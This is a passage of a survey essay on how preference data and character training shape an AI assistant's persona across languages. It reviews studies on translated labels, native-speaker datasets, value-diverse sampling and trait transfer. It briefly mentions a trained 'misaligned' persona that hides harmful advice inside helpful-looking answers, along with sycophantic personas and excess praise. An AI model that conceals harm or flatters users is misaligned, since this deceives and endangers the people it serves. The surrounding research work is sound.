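$$\mathcal{L}_M(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\ell}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta;\ell);\,\ell\big)\Big]$$

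where $\ell$ is a language with plenty of data, $\mathcal{L}(\theta;\ell)$ is the ordinary preference loss in that language, and $\alpha$ is the size of a trial step. The program takes one trial step on some Spanish pairs and tests the result on other Spanish pairs. It does the same for other languages, and then adjusts the shared starting point so that the trial steps would have worked better. Training on the hundred Romanian pairs begins from there.

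With 100 pairs in the target language, meta-learning raised win rates by up to 33.4% over the other methods. The advantage shrank as data grew. With 40,000 French pairs, BLOOM 7.1B reached 71.4% after meta-learning and 73.7% after ordinary training on several languages followed by French. How closely the languages were related made no clear difference. For French, starting from Romance languages worked about as well as starting from Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi.

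The study measured win rates with a reward model trained on the full preference dataset. Much of that data came from Okapi, so a high win rate partly reflects how well the model's answers match ChatGPT's rankings of English translations. This measures quality only narrowly and barely measures the assistant's manner.

If the model starts from a point that adapts quickly, a hundred carefully written preference pairs might be enough to correct a habit in Romanian. But the model would pick up the personal habits of one or two annotators just as quickly, which could harm the shared persona. The same risk exists in Aya's smallest languages.

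*CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) also used 100 preference pairs per language, but took them from professional translators' corrections of machine translations. The corrected text is the preferred answer, and the raw translation is the rejected one. In one German pair, the machine had left the English word "Turncoat" in the text, and the editor replaced it with *Verräter*, the German for "traitor". These preferences come from people working in the target language, although at least one German pair has the same sentence on both sides and so contains no preference.

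The 800 pairs cover Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Every prompt asks for a translation, but Llama 3.1 8B also improved at general conversation. On a test that GPT-4-Turbo scored from 1 to 10, the average over seven languages was 7.03 before training, 7.09 after DPO and 7.40 after CAPO. French, Spanish and Japanese had no training pairs, but each gained between 0.3 and 0.4 points with CAPO. German fell from 7.43 to 7.07.

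It is unclear why CAPO did better than DPO. CAPO drops the reference model and adds to the loss the ratio of the preferred answer's log-probability to the rejected one's. Because log-probabilities are negative, this ratio is small when the model clearly favours the preferred answer, the opposite of what Pokharel and colleagues describe. For example, the ratio is 0.5 when the preferred answer has a log-probability of −10 and the rejected one −20, and 2 when the values are swapped. The measured gains may still be real, but this explanation for them doesn't work.

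For character training, the source of the preference pairs may be more useful than the new loss. A company could translate its assistant's English answers and ask native speakers to edit them until they sounded like the intended assistant. Each edit would provide a preference about tone.

### Does the preference survive translation?

Translating a preference pair means translating both answers and keeping the label. This assumes that speakers of the other language would prefer the same answer as the English-speaking judge did.

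It is safe to assume that a preference label still holds after translation when one answer contains a factual error. Suppose someone asks whether water boils at a lower or higher temperature on a mountain. The preferred answer is "lower, because the air pressure is lower", and the rejected answer is "higher, because the air is colder". The preferred answer is still the correct one in Korean, so a Korean reader will agree with the label unless the translation garbles one of the answers.

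Suppose someone asks for comments on a speech for their sister's wedding. One answer says, "The opening is dull, and the joke about her ex will embarrass everyone. Cut both." The other says, "Your affection for her really comes through. The guests might find the joke about her ex awkward, and a shorter opening could help." Both answers contain the same two criticisms. An American judge prefers the blunt answer because it is clear, and a developer translates the pair into Japanese. If most Japanese readers would understand both criticisms from the gentle answer and find the blunt one insulting, the label is wrong for the Japanese pair, and training on it would teach the model to insult people in Japanese.

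Translation may also change the tone, as it can with instruction data. In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025), bilingual speakers compared translations from a method designed to preserve style with translations produced by a simple instruction to preserve it. They judged that the designed method kept the original style better 61% of the time for politeness and 63% for formality. Better translation can therefore reduce this problem, but readers may still dislike a tone that has been translated accurately.

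Wrong labels of this kind do more damage than random mistakes, such as a translator occasionally mixing up two answers. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but if the blunter answer is marked as better in every pair about criticism, all of those pairs train the model to be blunter.

The best evidence for the assumption comes from *M-RewardBench*, in which Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated an English test for reward models into 23 languages and kept the original labels. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish mostly agreed with those labels. But about half of the 2,869 examples test reasoning, where one answer is usually wrong, and the researchers removed prompts with ideas specific to English, so the test contains few cases like the wedding speech.

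Reward models often chose differently in other languages than in English, mostly in ordinary chat and less in reasoning or safety. Some of these changes are probably mistakes, and others might suit the language better. Gureja and colleagues can't separate the two, because their test counts every departure from the English label as an error. A model's own preferences can also reverse in translation. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of stereotypes in eight languages, describes one test item on which every model leaned strongly the same way in English, but the preference reversed in some of the other languages.

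Having a model write new answers in each language avoids translated labels, but it may still rely on the assumption that speakers of different languages prefer the same answers. The reward model in *CroCo* was trained only on English comparisons, so it scored Danish answers using preferences learned from English ones. It agrees with the labels in *M-RewardBench* 88.2% of the time across 23 languages, but those labels also came from English. Only comparisons by speakers of each language could show whether they share the preferences the model learned.

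Even when a label correctly records which answer readers prefer, the developer has to decide what the assistant should be like. If readers in some language preferred an answer without the joke about the ex, a developer who wants a frank assistant might still mark the franker answer as preferred.

### Better answers or a different character

All these studies measure the general quality of answers, or performance on tests of knowledge and comprehension. In the Cohere study, GPT-4-Turbo's instructions defined a good answer as one that is in the right language, answers the request, makes sense, and is grammatical and fluent. They don't mention tone, honesty or warmth.

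The same study found that preference training made news summaries longer, though nobody had asked for this. The original Aya 23 wrote 138 tokens on average, the best DPO model 234 and the best RLOO model 171. Preference training can therefore change a model's manner unintentionally, but these averages cover 15 languages and don't show whether the change was equal in all of them.

Quality improved unevenly across languages. After RLOO on 230,000 prompts, the trained model won 62.0% of comparisons with the original model in Hindi and lost 26.0%. In French, it won 49.5% and lost 42.5%. With only 200 prompts per language, some of this difference is chance. But if manner shifts as unevenly as quality, preference training could widen the differences in persona between languages even while improving the assistant in all of them.

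Some parts of character may transfer more easily than others. Whether to mention the bad joke in a wedding speech is a choice of content, and a model could plausibly learn it from English and German pairs and apply it in Turkish. How to say it kindly depends more on the language, and English pairs don't show which form of "you" the assistant should use in Turkish. To find out what transfers, researchers would need to train a model in a few languages on pairs whose answers are equally correct and complete but differ in manner, then ask speakers of other languages how the assistant comes across.

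## Preferences collected from speakers themselves

Only Japanese readers can settle whether blunt comments on a wedding speech sound insulting in Japanese. Several projects have asked speakers to compare answers in their own languages. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected 40,476 comparisons, about a fifth of them in languages other than English. IndoPref, made by Wiyono and colleagues, covers only Indonesian. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) presents a French government website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which was collected in five countries.

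| Dataset | Who judged | Comparisons and languages | Prompts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Hired speakers, 3–5 per comparison | 8,063 in 13 languages, 30% of them Chinese | ChatGPT conversations that users shared before April 2023 | 0.857 (weighted kappa), after filtering |
| IndoPref | Two groups of native speakers | 4,099 in Indonesian | 522, many of them new | 0.965 for relevance, 0.862 for fluency (Krippendorff's alpha) |
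| compar:IA | Unpaid visitors | Over 250,000 votes, about 89% of the data in French | The visitors' own | None, as each visitor judges their own conversation |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 hired people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319, of which 66% are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi | Some prepared, some the judges' own | At least ten judges for each of 2,582 prompts, so that others can study disagreement |

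None of the four has much data in a low-resource language. The Aya volunteers covered many more languages, but they wrote examples instead of comparing answers.

### What the judges agreed about

Kappa and alpha both measure agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The figures in the table look excellent on that scale, but they are weak evidence about character. In IndoPref they measure agreement on relevance and fluency, and a curt answer can be as relevant and fluent as a warm one. They don't cover the judges' choice of an overall favourite for each prompt.

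NVIDIA's figure is high partly because the team filtered out disagreement. For each comparison, it kept the three ratings that were closest together, and if even those were far apart, it dropped the comparison as too subjective or carelessly judged. If two of four Korean judges strongly preferred a blunt comment on a speech and the other two strongly preferred a gentle one, the pair would be dropped. The filter makes sense for a developer who wants to know which answer is correct, but it discards many of the cases in which people disagree about manner.

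Wang and colleagues found one difference in manner when they trained one reward model on their English comparisons and another on their multilingual ones. When a correct answer and a wrong one were both short, each model picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was long, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English-trained model and 78.3% for the multilingual one. An assistant that learns from the English-trained model is therefore more likely to become long-winded. Language may not be the cause, because a different company recruited the multilingual judges and some of the prompts came from a different source.

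IndoPref also shows how well a model can judge in place of speakers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 12 models that Wiyono and colleagues tested, predicted the Indonesian judges' preference 74.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 was right 69.8% of the time, or 63.5% when its instructions were also in Indonesian. Newer models may do better, but most of the win rates in studies of multilingual training come from GPT models of GPT-4.1's generation or earlier, often in languages where nobody compared the model's choices with speakers' choices.

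The choice of speakers also matters. Meta wrote its instructions in English and wanted explanations in English, so it required all its judges to know some English. This excluded people who speak only Hindi, who depend most on an assistant's Hindi. The judges for *CARE* (2025), a set of comparisons about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, were mostly international students, plus five Japanese workers who had lived abroad. The French website reaches a broader public, including many school classes, but it collects no personal details, so it is unclear whom its votes represent. Its licence also forbids training on answers from proprietary models.

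### People can choose only among the answers on offer

Zhang and colleagues focus on a problem that would remain even with a perfect sample of speakers. Suppose a thousand people in Brazil each judge two answers to "My father died last month and I can't concentrate."

- Answer A: "Grief takes time. Be patient with yourself."
- Answer B: "Try talking to a friend or a counsellor."

Suppose also that 600 of them would most like an answer C, which mentions prayer and their faith. C isn't offered, so they pick whichever of A and B they mind less, and B wins by 550 votes to 450. The dataset contains a mild preference for B. The DPO loss will raise B relative to A, but it has no term for C because C appears in no pair. Asking ten thousand people would only measure the preference for B more precisely. If C had been among the answers, 600 people would have chosen it, and the loss would have compared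 it with A and B.

The same thing can happen with an assistant's manner. If a model softens all its criticism in Hindi, Hindi speakers can choose only between soft answers, and nobody learns whether they would have preferred a frank one. Generating more answers, as *CroCo* did, doesn't help if all of them are soft.

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the five countries. They prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, and showed each person 20 of them with four answers each. One answer was the default from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers picked the other three by hand so that two were at opposite ends of a scale of values and one was balanced. Most prompts used one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional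 values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as personal autonomy and diversity.

People's scores in every country were spread widely over both scales, but when the 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. On at least one scale, 59% of people leaned further towards tradition or security than any of the models did.

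The 41% figure excludes every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 51% in France and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The researchers excluded these cases because the default answer usually gave people an additional secular or self-expressive option. The 41% therefore describes what people preferred among the hand-picked answers, and doesn't mean that the models' usual answers disappoint 59% of users.

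The survey also found what may be a persona gap. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models mostly expressed values similar to those they expressed in English, but in Hindi some of them moved towards tradition and security. Asked for an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity when answering in English, and about free access, accuracy and saving time when answering in Hindi. Hindi speakers might welcome the change, but there is no sign that Meta chose it.

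### Negatively correlated sampling

Developers usually produce the answers for a comparison by running a model several times on the same prompt. The runs are independent, so if a model rarely gives a traditional answer, a set of four will rarely contain one. Zhang and colleagues instead have the model write all four at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in context, so it is less likely to repeat a kind of answer it has already given. They call this negatively correlated sampling.

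With independent runs, 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional answer, averaged over the models, and 30% contained at least one that favoured survival values. With the new instruction the shares rose to 60% and 53%, although it mentions neither. A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to get there by repetition. If each independent answer has the same chance $p$ of being traditional, the chance of at least one in $n$ answers is

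$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $n=4$ and a result of 15%, $p$ is about 4%. Reaching 60% would take about 23 answers, and more if some prompts almost never produce a traditional answer. Few people would read and compare 23 answers.

The researchers then tested whether a model could learn from the more varied sets. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset in which 1,500 people had talked to 21 models about their values, and generated answers to them in different ways. A judge based on GPT-4o always chose the answer that best fitted one chosen value as the preferred one. The same judge then compared the trained model with the original. The table shows the win rates of Llama 3.1 8B after instruction tuning and DPO.

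| Value to be learned | Independent answers from one model | Independent answers from 21 models | Varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

Answers from one model that tries to vary them were more useful than answers from 21 models that don't, but not with every method. When the researchers only showed the same Llama model ten examples of preferred answers, its win rate for survival values was 42.8% with the varied answers and 49.4% with answers from the 21 models. Since one judge both labelled the data and scored the results, its errors don't affect the comparison between columns much, but the test gives little evidence of how people would rate the trained models.

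These experiments measure expressed values, which are part of the persona, but not most of its tone or habits. One of the paper's examples suggests that the method could cover those too. When asked "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o normally gave four answers that all cheerfully agreed. Under the new instruction, one answer said that the user might need a break and some company, while another suggested working on the task for just five minutes. A choice between those two answers could help a developer decide how indulgent its assistant should be.

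Community Alignment used this method for nearly all its answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) later examined whether people in such datasets reward a model for agreeing with them. In the English part of Community Alignment, the chosen answer was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%, so these judges apparently didn't favour flattery. A breakdown by language would show whether Hindi speakers reward agreement more. If they do, their preferences could explain some of the extra praise that Claude gives in Hindi.

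### Survey answers turned into comparisons

Paying people in dozens of countries is expensive. Meta's supplier paid its judges $28 to $90 an hour. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from existing answers in the Integrated Values Survey, which contains interviews with 156,658 people in 92 countries. The researchers chose 100 people from each of 20 countries to match the national mix of sex, age and education. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to behave and dropped those about facts or personal practice.

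For each person and group of questions, a language model received the person's answers, age, occupation and other details. It then wrote five realistic requests for advice, each with one response that fitted the person's views and one that opposed them. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred response advises against it. The paper reports about 500,000 comparisons, although five for each of 2,000 people and 41 question groups would make 410,000. All are in English, because the researchers wanted to separate values from language.

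Converting the survey answers into comparisons preserved much of what distinguishes the countries. A simple classifier correctly identified which of five countries a person came from 89.4% of the time using the survey answers and 78.0% of the time using the generated comparisons, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate Llama 3.1 8B for each of these five countries. They tested the models on 900 dilemmas, such as whether to compete with colleagues for a promotion. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared the averages with scores from GLOBE, an older study of managers in 62 societies. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, where it fell from 1.30 to 0.94 points. Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced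 the error by at most 6.3%. This fits Pourdavood's finding that a description of the user's background hardly changes a model's positions.

Human evaluators also noticed the difference. In India, Brazil and Japan, 104 people compared pairs of answers and chose the one more typical of values in their country. Overall, they picked the trained model's answer over the original model's with a probability of 66%. The figure was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result could be chance. In a second comparison, against a model trained on Community Alignment, the figures were 62% in India and 52% in Brazil. The researchers had selected the prompts on which the two models' scores differed most, so ordinary conversations would probably show a smaller difference. The evaluators were also judging what was typical of their country, which can differ from what they want from an assistant.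 One Japanese evaluator wrote that society there emphasises harmony but that individual expression mattered more to them personally.

The five trained models also ended up much more alike than the five countries are, keeping only about 18% of the distance between the national profiles. Instruction tuning on the preferred answers alone kept up to 30%, so DPO seems to be part of the cause. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a shift that all five models share. One could test this by scoring the Indian model against Japan's profile and checking whether it fits almost as well as the Japanese model does.

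### A language is not a country

Training a model for an Indian language such as Hindi can teach it to write the language well without changing its values. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained for Indian languages with six global ones. The Indian models matched Indian answers to value surveys no better than the global models did, and an average American respondent matched those answers more closely than any of the models. Some of the Indian models were further from Indian views than the models they were built on. When 115 Indians wrote short texts about subjects such as a favourite festival, suggestions from both an Indian and a global model made their writing more Western or more exotic. The models tested are mostly small and already old.

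Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale reached a similar conclusion for Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese in *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025). Google's Gemma models came closer to local opinion as their command of a language improved, but OpenAI's models showed no such tendency outside English. Improving a model's language skills may also bring its values closer to local ones, but developers can't rely on this.

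Matching values to languages also assumes that each language has one set of values. Portuguese is an official language in both Brazil and Portugal, but survey answers from the two countries differ clearly. Community Alignment's Portuguese comparisons all come from people living in Brazil, so a model that learned values from them would apply Brazilian values to a user in Lisbon. People in the same country may also use different languages. Half of the Indians in Meta's survey chose to read the prompts in Hindi and half in English. Under this approach, two neighbours in Delhi could get different advice about the same family quarrel, and the one writing in English would get advice adapted to Americans. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore classifies cultures by region rather than language.

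National values are a crude target too. In Meta's survey, the two value scales explained little of the variation between countries but much of the variation within each one. This is compatible with the classifier that identified people's countries 89.4% of the time, because the classifier combined answers to dozens of questions, many on contested moral subjects. Small average differences on many questions can reveal a person's country even when neighbours disagree on each of them. The prompts in Meta's survey were also more ordinary, such as requests for productivity tips. National differences probably matter more when someone asks about caring for elderly parents than when they want help with a headline.

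### Local values or one character

Matching local values and keeping one character are different aims, and a dataset that serves one can work against the other. If a company trained a separate model on each country's part of *PLURAL*, its assistant would differ between countries, but this would not be a persona gap because the company chose the differences. If the company then selected the model by the user's language, a user in Lisbon could get the model trained on Brazilian data, and that unintended difference would be a persona gap.

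The best argument for local values is that an assistant always has some values, and those now come largely from American companies and English data. Keeping them the same everywhere spreads one group's outlook to people who had no say in it. It can also lead to poor advice, because someone in Osaka who competes openly for a promotion may face consequences that a colleague in Chicago wouldn't. Collecting comparisons from local speakers gives them at least some influence over a product they use every day.

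However, an assistant that follows the national average treats each user as a typical citizen, which many are not. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their method risks this kind of stereotyping. The method also reproduces whatever views people gave in the survey. If a respondent said that men should have more right to a job than women, the data contains well-written answers defending that view, and a woman asking for career advice might receive one. A single character protects her from that. It also lets a bilingual user trust that a business plan will get the same verdict in either language, and it gives outsiders one standard to hold the company to. But a single character is not neutral, because someone has to write it, and if only Californians do, the complaint about exported values still applies.

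The two aims conflict less than they seem to if the character includes paying attention to circumstances. A frank and considerate adviser can tell the employee in Osaka about the likely downsides of competing openly without deciding that harmony should come first. How far the assistant may adapt depends on which traits the developer wants to keep fixed.

A developer who wants one character in every language still needs speakers' judgments, but has to ask them a different question. Meta told its judges to rely only on their own opinions and preferences, and *PLURAL*'s evaluators judged what was typical of their country. Neither kind of judgment shows whether an answer in Hindi comes across as frank and kind in the way the developer intended. To learn that, the developer would have to give Hindi speakers a description of the assistant and ask which answer fits it better. The answers would also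 have to differ in manner, so the developer could adapt Meta's instruction to request four levels of frankness instead of diverse values.

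## Character training and whether it carries over to other languages

Character training also starts with a written description of the assistant. Companies don't disclose the full details of their methods, but Maiya and colleagues published a complete procedure in November 2025, along with code, data and trained models. They applied it to three small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

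### From a constitution to a trained model

The researchers wrote a constitution by hand for each of 11 personas: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, flourishing and misaligned. The flourishing assistant tells people hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, and the misaligned one hides harmful advice in answers that look helpful. Each constitution has about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" for the humorous persona. The researchers revised the wording after testing early versions of the models.

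A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, then acts as the teacher. Before each conversation, the researchers give it the constitution and instructions to express these traits without mentioning them. GLM 4.5 Air writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers begin that reasoning with a sentence about expressing its character. The model in training, called the student, answers the same prompts without any of this. Each DPO pair uses the teacher's answer as preferred and the student's as rejected. The training examples leave out the constitution and the teacher's reasoning, so the student has to learn to show the character by default.

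Some of the prompts came from LIMA, an instruction dataset. The researchers also wrote several prompts for each statement in a constitution to bring out particular traits, and had Llama 3.3 70B produce more in the same style. This stage used about 6 million tokens for each combination of model and persona.

In the last stage, which Maiya and colleagues call introspection, the student writes about itself. It gives 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts, which ask for things like a diary entry or a long Wikipedia-style biography. In one biography, the Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Two copies of the student also hold 2,000 conversations of ten turns each. In half of them the copies can talk about anything, and in the other half they are invited to reflect on themselves. The resulting 12,000 texts, about 8 million tokens,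 are used for a final round of instruction tuning.

Introspection is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. Asked for a haiku, the original Llama wrote about snow and moonlight, and the humorous version still wrote about snow after DPO. After introspection, it wrote a haiku that begins "My thoughts are popcorn". This is a single example, but the full procedure also did better in the robustness tests.

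### Tests of the trained personas

A model's answers to a personality questionnaire match people's impressions of it only weakly, so Maiya and colleagues looked at its choices instead. They gave the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one of them without saying which. The model then answered a random prompt from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had picked. From 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits, they calculated an Elo score for each trait, as chess federations do for players. If traits $a$ and $b$ have scores $R_a$ and $R_b$, the model should pick $a$ over $b$ with probability

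$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}}$$

A trait with a score of 1,200 should therefore win about 76% of the time against one with 1,000.

Before character training, the three models had rather different preferences. Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama more colloquial, and Gemma more excitable. The average correlation between their trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution. Training also made the models avoid traits opposed to the intended ones, although the constitutions describe only what the assistant should be like.

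If one constitution can bring three different models to nearly the same character, it might also bring one model's Hindi and English personas closer together. But all three models had gone through the training, while training in English might leave a Hindi persona largely unchanged.

To test how well the models kept their new characters, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the 11 personas from an answer, then added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." to 500 prompts. Models given only a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Activation steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction while it writes, kept Llama and Gemma in character well but worked poorly in Qwen. On average, the models with the full character training stayed in character best.

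In another test, the original model wrote the first answer, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more." The earlier answer could easily draw it back into the original model's manner. The table gives F1 scores for how well the classifier recognised the intended persona in the second answer. F1 combines the share of a persona's cases that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that persona. A perfect score is 1, and guessing among 11 personas gives about 0.09.

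| Model | After DPO only | After DPO and introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Maiya and colleagues report no results for languages other than English. They took the 500 prompts from the PURE-DOVE dataset because it was a source of good English data, and they built the classifier from ModernBERT, a model trained mainly on English text and code. Some prompts in the preference test may not have been in English, since WildChat contains conversations in many languages, but the scores combine all the prompts. The study shows that a developer can give a small model a fairly stable character in English, but it leaves open whether the Llama model trained to be sarcastic is also sarcastic in another language, such as Korean.

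### Where another language could enter

A developer who wants an assistant to give candid criticism kindly might write in the constitution, "When people show me their work, I tell them its biggest weakness plainly, and I make it clear that I want them to succeed."

A suitable prompt would be the first chapter of a novel with the message "I'm sending this to agents tomorrow. Thoughts?" The teacher might answer, "The sisters' argument is very funny, but nothing happens for eight pages before it, and most agents will stop reading. Could you open with the argument?" The student, which isn't shown the constitution, might answer, "What a wonderful start! You could perhaps tighten the pacing a little. Good luck tomorrow!" Training on many such pairs teaches the student to point out the flaw.

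Translating the constitution into Hindi could change the trait it describes before training begins, because a Hindi word for "plainly" might suggest clarity to one reader and rudeness to another. An English constitution avoids this, but it may lead the model to answer in English. When Yoo and colleagues tested a long instruction to play a character, they translated it along with the request, because otherwise Qwen3-32B often answered in English whatever language the request was in.

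The prompts also matter, because translated ones would keep American details such as literary agents and could miss situations in which Hindi speakers find criticism delicate, such as commenting on an older relative's poems. If a model's candour training covers only strangers' manuscripts, it may not be candid in those situations.

The teacher is probably the greatest risk. If GLM 4.5 Air softens its criticism in Hindi, it may not mention the slow opening even when given the constitution. The preferred answer would then flatter the writer almost as much as the rejected one, and training on the pair would teach little candour. A teacher can also be worse at playing a character in a language it knows less well, as Qwen3-32B was in low-resource languages.

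The student supplies the rejected answers, so how well it writes the language also affects what it learns. If its Hindi is clumsy and the teacher's is fluent, the pairs differ in fluency as well as candour, and the student may mostly learn to write better Hindi. During introspection, a student that is still too gentle in Hindi after DPO will write gentle Hindi conversations with a copy of itself, and training on them could strengthen the habit the developer wanted to remove.

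Maiya and colleagues used GLM 4.5 Air both as the teacher and as the judge of the traits their models chose. If it misclassified vague hints in Hindi as candid criticism, it would write such hints as the teacher and then label them candid as the judge. The researchers acknowledge that model-based judgments may be circular and recommend human raters, who would be even more important in a language the developer can't read.

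### Political opinions in five languages

The best evidence that a value can spread from English comes from research on political opinions. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) asked models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian whether they agreed with 239 statements. The statements came from voting advice applications, websites that help people in Europe find a party close to their views. They tested 15 models and kept the six whose answers were reasonably stable when the question was reworded. These six gave similar answers in all five languages, with few exceptions, such as somewhat stronger support for environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

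A model that gives similar answers in different languages may have one set of opinions that it uses in all of them, or it may have learned a separate set for each language that happens to agree with the others. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers changed the model's opinions in English and checked whether its opinions in the other languages changed in the same way.

The researchers took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos. They wrote prompts asking whether the model agreed or disagreed with each statement, using both orders of the answer options, which gave 20,000 DPO examples. In the left-wing version, the preferred answer was to agree with left-wing statements and disagree with right-wing ones. The right-wing version reversed the labels. They trained Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on each version.

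The opinions moved by nearly the same amount in all five languages. After training, Phi had no significant differences between languages. Llama had one, on expanding the welfare state, after right-wing training. All the training data was in English, so the change must have carried over to the other four languages.

This result concerns the persona, because an opinion about the welfare state is a value the assistant expresses. It is not evidence about tone, because the models only had to agree or disagree. Weeber and colleagues also asked the trained models to write opinionated summaries on four of the political subjects. The summaries moved in the expected direction, but most still leaned left, even after right-wing training. Training on short answers may therefore change free writing less than it changes short answers.

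All five languages are also Western and have plenty of text online. The researchers expect models to be more likely to depart from their English behavior in languages with less pretraining data. They cite an earlier study that trained models on texts in Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian and found that the models' cultural values changed differently across 12 test languages. Political opinions may transfer more evenly than other values, or the models may represent these five languages in unusually similar ways.

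### An English personality in Korean and Chinese models

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) moved personality traits between models by adding and subtracting the models' weights. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on English conversations that expressed either a high or a low level of one of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion, with 10,000 conversations for each. They then subtracted the original weights from the trained ones and called the difference a personality vector.

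They then added the vector to a Korean model that other developers had made from the same Llama model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+0.6\,\phi_{\text{Korean}}+1.4\,\phi_{\text{trait}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for the original Llama weights, $\phi_{\text{Korean}}$ for the weight changes that adapted the model to Korean, and $\phi_{\text{trait}}$ for the personality vector. The coefficients scale the Korean changes to 60% of their full size and the personality vector to 140%. The researchers did the same with a Chinese model. They asked the models questions from a personality test, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the scores for extraversion.

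| Model | With low extraversion | Unchanged | With high extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained directly in English | 1.95 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| Korean model with the English vector | 3.00 | 3.15 | 4.44 |
| Chinese model with the English vector | 2.13 | 2.25 | 3.75 |

High extraversion carried over well, raising the score by 1.29 points in the Korean model and 1.50 in the Chinese one, compared with 1.68 in the original English model. Low extraversion hardly carried over, lowering the score by 0.85 in the English model but only by 0.15 and 0.12 in the other two. Sun and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode personality and not just English wording, and the results for high extraversion support this. The results for low extraversion give developers less reason to expect that a vector meant to tone down a habit will work in every language.

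Adding the trait at 140% of normal strength also makes the transfer look somewhat stronger. Interview answers that describe the model as outgoing may not predict how it behaves when someone asks for help with a tax form.

### A questioning assistant in seven languages

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, Malíčková (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer excuses and complaints with short, probing questions. When a user says "I'll start exercising on Monday," for example, the model should question the plan instead of giving advice. The training used 1,458 conversation pairs and then DPO on 440 preference pairs. The test had ten prompts in each of seven languages.

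| Language | Replies ending in a question mark | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 60% | 4.1 |
| English | 30% | 4.8 |
| French | 20% | 5.3 |
| Italian | 10% | 5.1 |
| Slovak | 0% | 3.2 |
| German | 0% | 5.6 |
| Portuguese | 0% | 5.8 |

These figures are very weak evidence that the trait transfers to some languages and not to others. Slovak, the source language of the training, scored zero. If the trait didn't appear in the language in which the model was supposed to learn it, the other scores can't show how well it spread from there. In places, the paper also calls the training data multilingual, so it is unclear which languages were new to the model.

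Ten prompts are also too few to measure the rate precisely. A model that asks a question between about 26% and 88% of the time could plausibly score six out of ten, and one that asks up to 30% of the time could plausibly score zero. The measure only checks whether the reply ends in a question mark, so it counts "Shall I write you a plan?" but not "Tell me what stopped you". German reached about 48% in another of the paper's tests, which counted a question anywhere in a longer exchange. Portuguese is very close to Spanish, which had the highest score, yet Malíčková attributes the zeros in German and Portuguese to their distance from the training language.

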